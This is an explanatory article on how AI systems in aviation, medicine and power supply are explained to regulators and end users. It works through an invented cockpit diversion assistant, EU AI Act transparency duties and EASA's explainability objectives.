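# Explaining AI system behaviour to regulators and end users in safety-critical industries

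## Who needs an explanation, and what kinds there are

An explanation of an AI system is information about why the system produced a particular output, or about how it behaves in general. The field that develops ways to obtain this information is called explainable AI (XAI), and it has its roots in the expert systems of early AI research. Explanations matter most in industries where a wrong output can injure or kill people, such as aviation, medicine, road and rail transport, and nuclear power. In these industries, a regulator has to decide whether a system is safe enough to enter service. Later, a pilot, clinician, driver or plant operator has to decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to act on its output.

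### Trained models and conventional software

Conventional software for a critical system begins with written requirements. In aviation, engineers first specify what the aircraft must do, then derive requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, and only then write the code. A reviewer can trace requirements to code and back. If a warning light comes on at the wrong moment, an engineer can find the instruction that switched it on and the requirement it should have met.

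To build a trained model, developers instead collect examples of the task, choose a type of model and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop of training, measuring and refining that the standards of the time gave no basis for assuring. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2024, describes the links between one level of requirements and the next as "broken". A large neural network may hold thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and no designer can trace them to a higher-level requirement.

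Access to a model's weights is of limited help to a reviewer. McDermid and colleagues point out that the features a model has learned may not match the ones a person would use. Some image systems also misclassify an object after a change too slight for a human to see. Reviewers have to look in the training data for much of what they would once have looked for in the code. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told Asia-Pacific authorities in September that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. For a self-driving car, that might mean showing that the training data cover every type of road junction in the country where the car will drive.

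### An invented example: the diversion assistant

When a technical failure, bad weather or a passenger's illness keeps a flight from reaching its planned destination, the pilots choose where to land instead. A manufacturer might seek approval for a cockpit assistant that helps with this choice. The assistant uses a model trained on records of past diversions to rank the airports within range by weather, runways, nearby medical facilities and the fuel that would remain on landing. The crew still makes the decision and flies the aircraft. The model stays fixed between software versions, so it is what the FAA calls "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI", which keeps changing in service.

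The assistant is invented, but Zhang, Feger and colleagues built a similar research prototype and tried it with 32 professional pilots (*Beyond Recommendations*, 2024). One version recommends up to three airports and marks in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely meets or fails. Pilots can read and edit the pre-defined criteria. The invented assistant ranks airports with a trained model, so it has no list of criteria for the pilot to read.

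Suppose a passenger develops chest pains while the plane is cruising. The assistant ranks airport B, 40 minutes away, above airport A, 25 minutes away. Several people have reason to ask why, and they want different answers.

### Who asks, and what they ask

| Who | With the diversion assistant | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Certification staff, an independent assessor | Does the ranking rest on sound grounds in all the conditions the approval would cover, and where does it fail? |
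| End user | The pilots | Why B and not A, and what has the ranking left out? |
| Affected person | The sick passenger and everyone else in the cabin | Why did we land there, and was it right for me? |
| Developer | The manufacturer's engineers | Which inputs or gaps in the data cause the errors, and how can we fix them? |
| Investigator | An accident investigation body | What did the crew see at that moment, and what produced it? |

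An investigator is essentially a reviewer who arrives after the event. Other papers divide the groups differently. McDermid and colleagues list eight, adding insurers, courts and the companies that submit a system for authorisation. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists five, including the general public and lawyers. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) derives four from the EU's AI Act: the provider who develops a model, the auditor who checks it, the deployer who uses it and the subject affected by the result. The groups can also overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites an interview study whose participants did not fall into clearly distinct groups, and a driver is both an end user and an affected person.

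Documents use the same names for different groups, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In EASA's 2024 Concept Paper on machine learning, the "end user" is the pilot or air traffic controller, the "user" is the technician or administrator who maintains the product, and the "subject" is the person whom the system affects. McDermid and colleagues call a clinician or remote pilot an "expert user" and use "end user" for car drivers and online shoppers.

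In the cockpit example, the reviewer has months and extensive documentation. The reviewer would want to know how the manufacturer selected the diversion records, whether they include winter operations and small airports, what happens to the ranking when a weather report is missing or hours old, and where the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is specified to work) ends. The captain has perhaps a minute, and wants to know why B ranks above A, whether B only just meets the fuel or runway requirements, how old the weather report is, and whether the list takes account of this morning's runway closure. Information about how the system was trained is of no use at that point. EASA's guidance similarly separates explainability for development and later analysis from explainability for operation.

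The groups also need explanations at different times. The reviewer needs them before the system enters service, the pilot needs them together with the output, and the investigator and the passenger ask for them afterwards. Their purposes differ too. McDermid and colleagues distinguish several, including checking compliance with a rule, judging how much confidence to place in one output, and contesting an output that harmed someone.

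### Kinds of explanation

Transparency is the wider duty to disclose a system's purpose, data, performance and limits, whether or not anyone explains its individual outputs. For example, a manual page that lists the regions missing from the assistant's training records provides transparency without explaining any of the assistant's rankings.

Definitions of "explainability" vary a good deal, so it helps to compare them before comparing requirements. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) found no consensus among people who work on AI standards about what "explainability" or "interpretability" means. In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. EASA uses "explainability" for a capability and "explanation" for the information it produces.

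An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. The manufacturer could have built the assistant as a short list of rules: strike out every airport where the aircraft would land below its fuel reserve, strike out every runway too short for it, and in a medical emergency put the option with the shortest time to a hospital first. A captain could work through these rules on paper. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are also interpretable.

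A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. For the assistant, it might be that runway length and fuel on landing affect the ranking most, and medical facilities affect it very little. A local explanation covers one output. For example, it might be that airport C ranks last tonight because there is ice on its runway. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York safety programme, Ward expects developers to need mostly global explanations and end users local ones. Investigators also tend to need local explanations, since they start from a single event.

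When people cannot read the model directly, software can compute a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the model has given its output. One method reruns the ranking hundreds of times with small changes to the inputs and reports which changes moved airport C. Another fits a simpler model, known as a surrogate model, to the outputs and presents the surrogate's rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) reports that most explanation systems in the machine learning literature of the late 2010s were post hoc to some degree. A post hoc explanation may differ from the model in places, and in general the only way to find those places is to probe for them.

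All of these methods describe a model without justifying it. A method may show that runway length counts heavily in the ranking, but whether it should is a question for the people who chose the records and the training target. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanations of a model have to lead back to those human decisions.

### An explanation can be plausible and false

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what drove the output, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two because an explanation can have either quality without the other. The dangerous case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every weight in the assistant's model, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but no use to anyone.

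Suppose the assistant prints a reason under each ranking, written by a separate text generator that the developers trained on the reasons pilots gave in reports on past diversions. For the passenger with chest pains, the screen shows "B first: hospital with cardiac unit near airport". The hospital exists, and any pilot would accept the reason, but it is not why the model ranked B first. In the model's training records, airports near large hospitals also tended to have long runways, and the model learned to rely on runway length. B stays first when engineers delete the hospital from its data, but drops to third when they shorten its runway in the data.

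No harm results on this flight. Some months later, however, the best hospital is near an airport with a short but adequate runway, and the assistant ranks that airport fourth. By then the pilots have read many times that hospitals decide the order, so they have reason to think there is no good hospital near that airport. A faithful global explanation would have warned the reviewer long before then.

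Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a generator that learns from human-written explanations. Nothing in its training ties the text it produces to the model's actual process. They add that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Large language models raise the same problem when they explain their own outputs, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes their tendency to favour plausible explanations to the way developers train them.

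Sheh and Monteath think that not every explanation has to be faithful. When a service robot has done something puzzling, they would accept an account that the user can follow and that fits the behaviour, even if it is not the true one. For compliance and forensic work, they want explanations drawn from the decision process itself. A cockpit display falls between these cases because it is meant to help the user, but the user may rely on it for the safety of an aircraft. It seems right to hold it to the stricter standard, especially since Sheh and Monteath warn that end users may be unable to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. Krutský and colleagues require every explanation to be faithful and call an unfaithful one useless at best.

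Asking pilots whether they find the explanations convincing does not show whether the explanations are faithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness. There is no direct measure of faithfulness, so researchers rely on stand-in tests that make different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

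### How approval works, and which documents bind

Approval starts with a requirement, which often states a result. For example, the FAA's performance-based rules require an aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The applicant, here the manufacturer, proposes a means of compliance, which is a method that the authority accepts for showing that the system meets the requirement. The applicant uses this method to produce evidence, such as test results, analyses and explanations of the model, and may organise it into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The authority then approves the system, approves it with limits, or refuses it. For trained models, the means of compliance is the weak point. The FAA wrote in 2024 that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI, and the agency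 was working with companies through issue papers tailored to each project.

Laws, guidance and standards that call for explanations differ in force. A law binds everyone in its scope. Guidance sets out how an authority expects applicants to satisfy the law, but an applicant can usually use another method if the authority agrees that it works as well. A standard comes from an industry or professional body such as SAE, RTCA or ISO, and is voluntary until a law, a contract or an authority adopts it. A standard's wording can make it seem mandatory. The IEEE draft, for example, sets requirements rather than guidelines, but they bind only organisations that want to call their systems compliant.

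Some of the relevant documents are also not final. EASA said its 2024 Concept Paper was not yet definitive guidance, but that applicants could use it to prepare for approval until formal rules or accepted means of compliance exist. EASA put a proposed third issue out for comment in June 2026, so definitions in the 2024 text may still change. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act (NPA 2025-07). The proposal is not binding, but a manufacturer whose project will run for several years would be unwise to ignore it.

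## What the EU AI Act requires, and which industries it reaches

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, and almost all of its duties to explain apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Makers of diagnostic software will have to comply with those duties directly, while makers of aircraft, cars and trains will mostly face them later, through rules written for each sector, such as the specifications EASA proposed in November 2025.

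*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and moved machinery into the group of products that the Act reaches only indirectly. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 or of Annexes III and IV. Older guides may therefore still describe a duty correctly but misstate when it applies and to whom.

### Which systems are high-risk

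An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers systems that are safety components of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or are themselves such products, if the product must pass an assessment by an independent body. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Many of these, such as hiring and credit scoring, have little to do with physical safety, but the list also includes emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of electricity. A provider can take a system out of the Annex III group by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and must document that assessment.

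The definition of "safety component", as amended in July 2026, covers a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and also one whose failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience. The diversion assistant probably does not qualify for this exclusion, even though the captain makes the decision. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if its purpose is to assist, and ranking an airport with a closed runway first could well be such a failure.

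Guidance on classification is still unsettled. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification (2026) to 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the legislators signed the new definition. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the draft gives "safety component" its own meaning under the AI Act, separate from its meaning in a sector's law, so an engineer who relies on the sector's definition could misclassify a system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

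### Direct and indirect reach

Annex I has two sections, and a safety-critical product's obligations under the Act depend heavily on which section lists the law that covers it. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B laws from nearly all of the Act. The classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and a group of closing articles that mostly amend other laws still apply. None of these provisions requires manufacturers to explain anything about their AI systems.

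| Product or use | Place in the Act | How the explanation duties arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, including diagnostic software | Annex I, Section A | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B (Section A until July 2026) | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, trains, marine equipment | Annex I, Section B | Through later sector rules | None set in the Act |
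| Civil aircraft | Annex I, Section B, for unmanned aircraft | Through later aviation rules | None set in the Act |
| Safety components in road traffic management and in electricity, gas, water and heating supply | Annex III, point 2 | Directly, but without Article 86 | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage | Annex III, point 5 | Directly, with Article 86 | 2 December 2027 |

The Annex I entry for civil aviation covers only unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them, which is narrower than many summaries suggest. On its wording, an airliner's cockpit falls outside Annex I. This makes little difference to the manufacturer, because the explanation articles would not apply directly even if the cockpit were covered. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components in civil aviation, and it is not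 limited to unmanned aircraft. Annex I contains no nuclear safety law, so a system in a nuclear plant would most likely be covered by the Annex III entry on electricity supply.

It is uncertain how much of the Act will be carried over into sector rules. A recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts read a law but creates no duty of its own) states that the Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. The aviation amendments are weaker and only oblige the Commission to take the requirements "into account". The duty for machinery is firmer, as the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

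Medical devices stayed in Section A, but their position could still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements it may limit include Articles 11, 13 and 14. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the medical device regulations and moving them to Section B. Both processes are relevant to device makers planning for 2028.

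The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus applies this exemption to a type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards. Hospitals could therefore still be buying systems that come without explanations well after 2028. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

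### What the provider must supply

The Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer of a system. For software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital. The radiologist, who is the end user, works for the deployer.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For the stroke software, these would state its purpose, its accuracy in testing and the measure used, and what lowers that accuracy, such as a patient moving during the scan. They would also warn of foreseeable risks to health and, when appropriate, report performance for particular groups of patients. Where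 applicable, they must describe any feature that helps explain an output, such as a heat map over the scan, and give the hospital the information it needs to interpret the output, such as what a score of 0.8 means.

*Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the software so that the radiologists overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. These aims can conflict. A heat map may help a radiologist interpret a correct result but also make a wrong one more convincing, so adding one does not necessarily satisfy Article 14.

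Reviewers get their explanation from the technical documentation required by *Article 11*, which must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess products) the information they need to check it. Under *Annex IV*, the provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how much the different parameters matter. The provider must also explain where the training data came from and how the developers selected and labelled them, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For a medical device, all of this goes in the same file as the documents required by device law. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

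Annex IV has no separate heading for evidence that an explanation is faithful, but a reviewer still has grounds to ask for it. The file must include an assessment of the technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs, and the metrics the provider used to measure compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. The instructions for use must also be correct. They would be wrong if they told the hospital that the heat map shows what the software relied on, and tests showed that it did not.

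### What affected people can demand

Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from a deployer that makes a decision affecting them on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is considerably less than an account of how the model calculated its output. Recital 171 describes the right as applying to decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word the article does not use, and adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

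In safety-critical industries, the right to an explanation applies to very few systems. It covers only those listed in Annex III, excluding point 2, critical infrastructure. For example, a patient whose place in the emergency queue depends on a triage system could use it, but a passenger on a diverted flight could not. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) asked the EU for guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful and that people can act on them, which suggests that the Act's wording leaves much unclear.

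The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. A hospital or emergency service that already uses such a system would be prudent to prepare an answer now.

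### Does Article 13 demand an explanation method?

Providers and their advisers can read Article 13 as requiring providers of opaque models to add an explanation method, such as a heat map or a list of the inputs that most affected the output, or as requiring only thorough documentation.

Recital 72 and Article 14 offer some support for the view that the Act requires an explainability method. Under Recital 72, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, which is more demanding than interpreting its output. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods". An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links explainability techniques to several paragraphs of Article 13 and treats them as directly supplying the information that explains an output. However, it presents them as practices that can help a provider comply, not as legal requirements.

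The case for documentation rests on the Act's qualifying phrases. Article 13 requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", and its items on explaining and interpreting outputs apply only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example, and only those that are available. None of these articles names a technique. The legislators could easily have required every high-risk system to explain each output if they had wanted to.

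Neither reading holds in its strict form. The first paragraph of Article 13 requires the system to be designed so that its outputs can be interpreted, and the second requires instructions. A good manual therefore cannot make up for an output that nobody could interpret. But an output can be interpretable without any explanation method. Suppose the stroke software gives a score, and the manual shows that eight in ten test patients who scored about 0.8 had a stroke. A radiologist can interpret that score and weigh it against the scan. If the software instead reports only "abnormal" for a scan of several hundred images, the radiologist does not know where to look, and the provider would need at least to mark the region.

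The better reading is that Article 13 requires a result and lets the provider choose how to achieve it. Whether a provider relies on documentation or heat maps, it should be able to show that radiologists who use them interpret the system's outputs correctly. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which may narrow the disagreement.

### Standards that could settle the details

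Harmonised standards would normally turn such a requirement into something an engineer can test. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of those bodies, is responsible for the AI Act standards. Its draft most relevant to Articles 13 and 14 is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

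The standards are late, which the Omnibus gives as a main reason for the postponement. The delay also makes it harder for some manufacturers to avoid an independent assessment. Certain Section A laws let a manufacturer do so if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would serve both the AI Act and the product laws, and to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act into existing risk and quality management.

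In the meantime, providers can use ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification. It sets out what different groups may want from an explanation, describes methods that can serve those aims, and relates them to the stages of a system's life cycle. It is useful for choosing a method and defending the choice, but it is not a harmonised European standard, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Under Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standards must describe its own solutions in detail and list the other standards and specifications it used, which can include this one.

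### Working out whether the duties apply

A provider can find its position by answering these questions in order:

1. Does the system belong to a product under Annex I, Section B, or to a crewed aircraft? If so, the product route brings no direct duty to explain, and the sector's own rules decide.
2. Does it fall under Section A, either as a safety component or as a product in its own right, and does that law require independent assessment? If so, Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply from 2 August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets.
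3. Whatever the answers so far, does Annex III list the use, with no exemption for low risk? If so, the same articles apply from 2 December 2027.
4. If Annex III lists it outside point 2, will deployers use it to make decisions about individuals? If so, they need to be ready for requests under Article 86.
5. Was the same type and model on the market before the relevant date, with no significant design change since? If so, Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not yet apply to it.

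The diversion assistant's manufacturer owes no explanation under Articles 11, 13 or 14 and should look to EASA, whose rules may introduce similar requirements. Annex III has no entry for cockpit systems, so the passenger with chest pains has no right under Article 86 to learn why the flight landed at airport B.

The stroke software is a medical device in its own right. EU device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis, so the stroke software is high-risk under the second question. The manufacturer has until August 2028 to prepare the file, the instructions and the oversight measures. The patient has no right under Article 86 unless the software also falls under Annex III. If the hospital's emergency department is meant to use it to decide whom to treat first, the software probably falls under Annex III, and the manufacturer should plan for December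 2027 instead.

Power-grid software that disconnects overloaded lines to prevent damage is a safety component in the supply of electricity, while a tool that only forecasts prices is not. The line-disconnecting controller needs interpretable outputs, instructions and a technical file by 2 December 2027. The provider assesses its own compliance, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones can require an advance check by a notified body, but an authority may ask for the documents later. If the controller cuts off a district where someone depends on a home ventilator, that person cannot use Article 86 to ask the grid operator why, because the article excludes systems listed in point 2 of Annex III.

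## What aviation regulators ask for

For the diversion assistant, the duty to explain will come from aviation rules. EASA has worked out such a duty in more detail than any other safety regulator, mostly in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper lists objectives for applicants to meet. For many of these objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method it expects to accept. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 concern explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, and EXP-10 to EXP-19 concern those for pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users.

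### How the need for explanation changes with the AI level

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. At Level 1, the end user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while the end user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either watches from a distance or is absent.

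| Level | EASA's example | What the end user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | An improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond what existing cockpit rules require |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | An assistant that offers the best diversion option | Enough to judge the advice before acting on it |
| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the system has decided or done |
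| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one pilot | Enough to discuss and adjust a shared plan |
| 3A, supervised automation | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B, full autonomy | A flight with no human involvement | Nothing, because there is no end user |

The diversion assistant is a Level 1B system and matches EASA's own example. If the manufacturer let it load the route to airport B into the flight computer without waiting for the pilots, it would move to Level 2. Level 1A adds no new duty because a display that leaves the pilots' work unchanged already falls under CS 25.1302. This certification specification for large aeroplanes requires the flight deck to prevent crew errors as far as possible and help crews manage those that still occur. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA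 also listed a Level 0 for systems that analyse information in the background and have no direct user or link to a decision.

The AI level determines only which explanations end users need. EASA expects engineers, authorities and investigators to need explanations at every level, and adjusts those mainly by criticality (how much harm a failure could do). The maker of a fully autonomous aircraft would still have to explain the system's behaviour to the authority and, after an accident, to investigators, even though there would be no pilot.

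EASA also limits what it will approve according to criticality. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware items from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept nothing graded A or B, and for models trained on unlabelled data it will accept only grade D. These limits apply however good the system's explanations are. The diversion assistant's grade would probably depend in part on whether a crew would notice a bad ranking in time. If the manufacturer argues that the crew would, the explanation on the display becomes part of the safety assessment and needs its own evidence.

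### Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators

EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, the planned work of showing that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Learning assurance can still leave the inside of a neural network opaque, so the Concept Paper adds separate objectives for explanation.

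Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and assumed expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant should state what explanations each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias left in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.

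For the diversion assistant, the tests with the deleted hospital and the shortened runway would serve this purpose. They expose an unintended behaviour, which the engineers can correct before the authority sees the system, or at least before a crew does.

Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents the methods that will meet these needs. A method can explain the model as a whole or a single output. EASA's examples come from a 2021 project with Daedalean, a company that worked with it on a camera-based landing system. These examples suit neural networks that process images. To explain the whole model, engineers can look for the images that most strongly activate part of the network. To explain a single output, they can produce a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

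EASA calls these methods illustrative, and they are not much help with a model that takes in runway lengths, fuel figures and weather reports. The assistant's manufacturer would have to propose another method, such as rerunning the ranking with changed inputs, and show that it meets the needs listed under EXP-02. The manufacturer would be wise to discuss the choice with EASA before building the display around it.

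### Confidence and operating conditions

EXP-04 to EXP-07 call for functions in the product itself. Under EXP-04, the system must be able to indicate its confidence in an output, based on actual measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty. A raw model score would not be enough unless the developers had checked what it means. If the assistant shows 90% confidence, the first-ranked airport should have been a suitable choice in about nine out of ten test cases with that figure. The figure helps the pilots decide how carefully to check the ranking, though it does not explain why B ranks above A.

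EXP-05 calls for monitoring whether the inputs are within the operational design domain. The check has to cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. Suppose the assistant's training records include airports up to 2,500 metres above sea level and temperatures down to minus 30 degrees, but no airport that was both very high and very cold. On a winter night in the mountains, the altitude and the temperature would each pass a range check, but a distribution check should show that the training records don't include the combination.

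EXP-06 extends this monitoring to whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits, and EXP-07 extends it to whether confidence stays at the specified level. For the assistant, the first check might catch a top-ranked airport that the aircraft cannot reach with its remaining fuel. The second would flag a ranking with 65% confidence if the manufacturer had specified a minimum of 80%. EXP-08 and EXP-09 cover recording this information for later analysis.

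The Concept Paper gives no method for monitoring inputs under EXP-05, and the monitoring can only be as good as the description of the operating conditions it relies on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) sets out processes and formal notation for writing such a description, to help developers comply with EASA's guidance. For the diversion assistant, the hard part would be deciding which combinations of weather, terrain, aircraft condition and emergency to include in the operating conditions.

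### What makes an explanation usable in operation

Under EXP-10, EASA asks the applicant to work out what explanation is needed for each output that matters to the end user's task. The assistant's ranking clearly needs an explanation. For the predicted fuel on landing, the pilots may need only the assumptions behind the figure. EASA then assesses explanations by five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

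**Understandability** (EXP-11) means the explanation is clear and unambiguous. The end user should perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of the task, and be able to act on it. A list of numerical weights for 20 inputs would fail this test in a cockpit, even if every number were right.

**Relevance** (EXP-12) means that the recipient can use the explanation to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation might include the system's goal, the context of its training, its reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, the sources of its data, and any trade-off between safety, operational needs and cost. Disclosing such trade-offs could be awkward for the assistant's manufacturer. If past crews often chose airports where their airline had maintenance staff, the model may have learned to favour those airports, and a captain with a sick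 passenger should know that.

**Level of abstraction** (EXP-13 and EXP-14) is the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA wants the applicant to set it according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. Long explanations take attention that a busy crew may not have, but very short ones may confuse them. The designer can fix the level in advance, the system can adapt it to the situation within set limits, or the product can let users choose it.

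A user's trust in a system is a questionable basis for deciding how much detail to show. EASA notes that a user who trusts the system may accept a less detailed explanation, but it also warns in its September 2026 paper that people may trust AI too much or too little. A pilot who trusts the assistant too much most needs to see that landing at airport B would leave the fuel close to the reserve. A manufacturer could reasonably let experienced pilots hide background information, but it should not let them hide narrow margins or warnings.

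**Timeliness** (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the explanation appears and whether the user can ask for more. Pilots get some of the explanation before the flight, when they learn about the system in training. EASA calls this knowledge "latent explainability", because pilots can use it later to work out the reasons for an output themselves. During the flight, information should come before any action that affects how the crew flies the aircraft, such as lowering the landing gear. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would allow it to come afterwards.

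Two further objectives connect the display to the monitoring functions. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should cover how to respond when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its limits. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act. Such information may well reduce the pilots' trust in the assistant. EASA accepts this because an explanation that warns of a malfunction should not make a system seem more trustworthy.

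### Validity has no agreed method

Under EXP-17, which covers **validity**, the applicant should ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. Validity is the only one of the five attributes for which Issue 02 gives no anticipated means of compliance. The single-sentence objective does not specify what would make an explanation valid.

It could mean that the explanation's statements are true, or that the explanation is faithful to the model. The assistant's message about the hospital with a cardiac unit is true but not faithful. It is also clear, short and on time, and a pilot would consider it relevant, so a review that checked only the other four attributes could easily approve it.

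The second reading fits the rest of the Concept Paper better. EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide information on how an application "produces its results", and requires that information to be reliable. A true remark about a nearby hospital does not meet this definition if the hospital had no effect on the ranking. An applicant should therefore plan to show that its explanations are faithful, and to agree with EASA on the tests it will use.

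The Concept Paper allows for cases where an applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective and may have to address the remaining risk by other means. For example, conventional software could remove every airport that the aircraft could not reach with its fuel reserve intact, whatever the model recommends. This would limit the harm from a bad ranking, but the display could still show false reasons for it. If the manufacturer cannot show that the reasons are faithful, it would do better to display only facts about each airport, without presenting them as the model's reasons.

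The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA does. It considers systems unsuitable for safety uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article on the proposed rules. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks. EASA instead accepts some opacity and limits the harm that an opaque model could do. That seems workable when a crew can check an assistant's advice against other information, but much less so when they have no time to check it.

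### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

EASA is now turning the Concept Paper into rules. Its terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the basis. They set out a regulatory framework that responds to the AI Act, a general set of acceptable means of compliance and guidance, and then changes to the rules for individual aviation domains. The first stage is NPA 2025-07, the November 2025 proposal.

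The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, told Halldale that the proposal's requirements are high-level and not tied to a particular technology. If so, the detailed methods would have to come from the means of compliance. EASA told Halldale that the proposal would limit the systems' criticality at first and rule out learning during operation. The ban on learning makes explanation easier, because the model in service remains the one the reviewer examined until the manufacturer submits a change.

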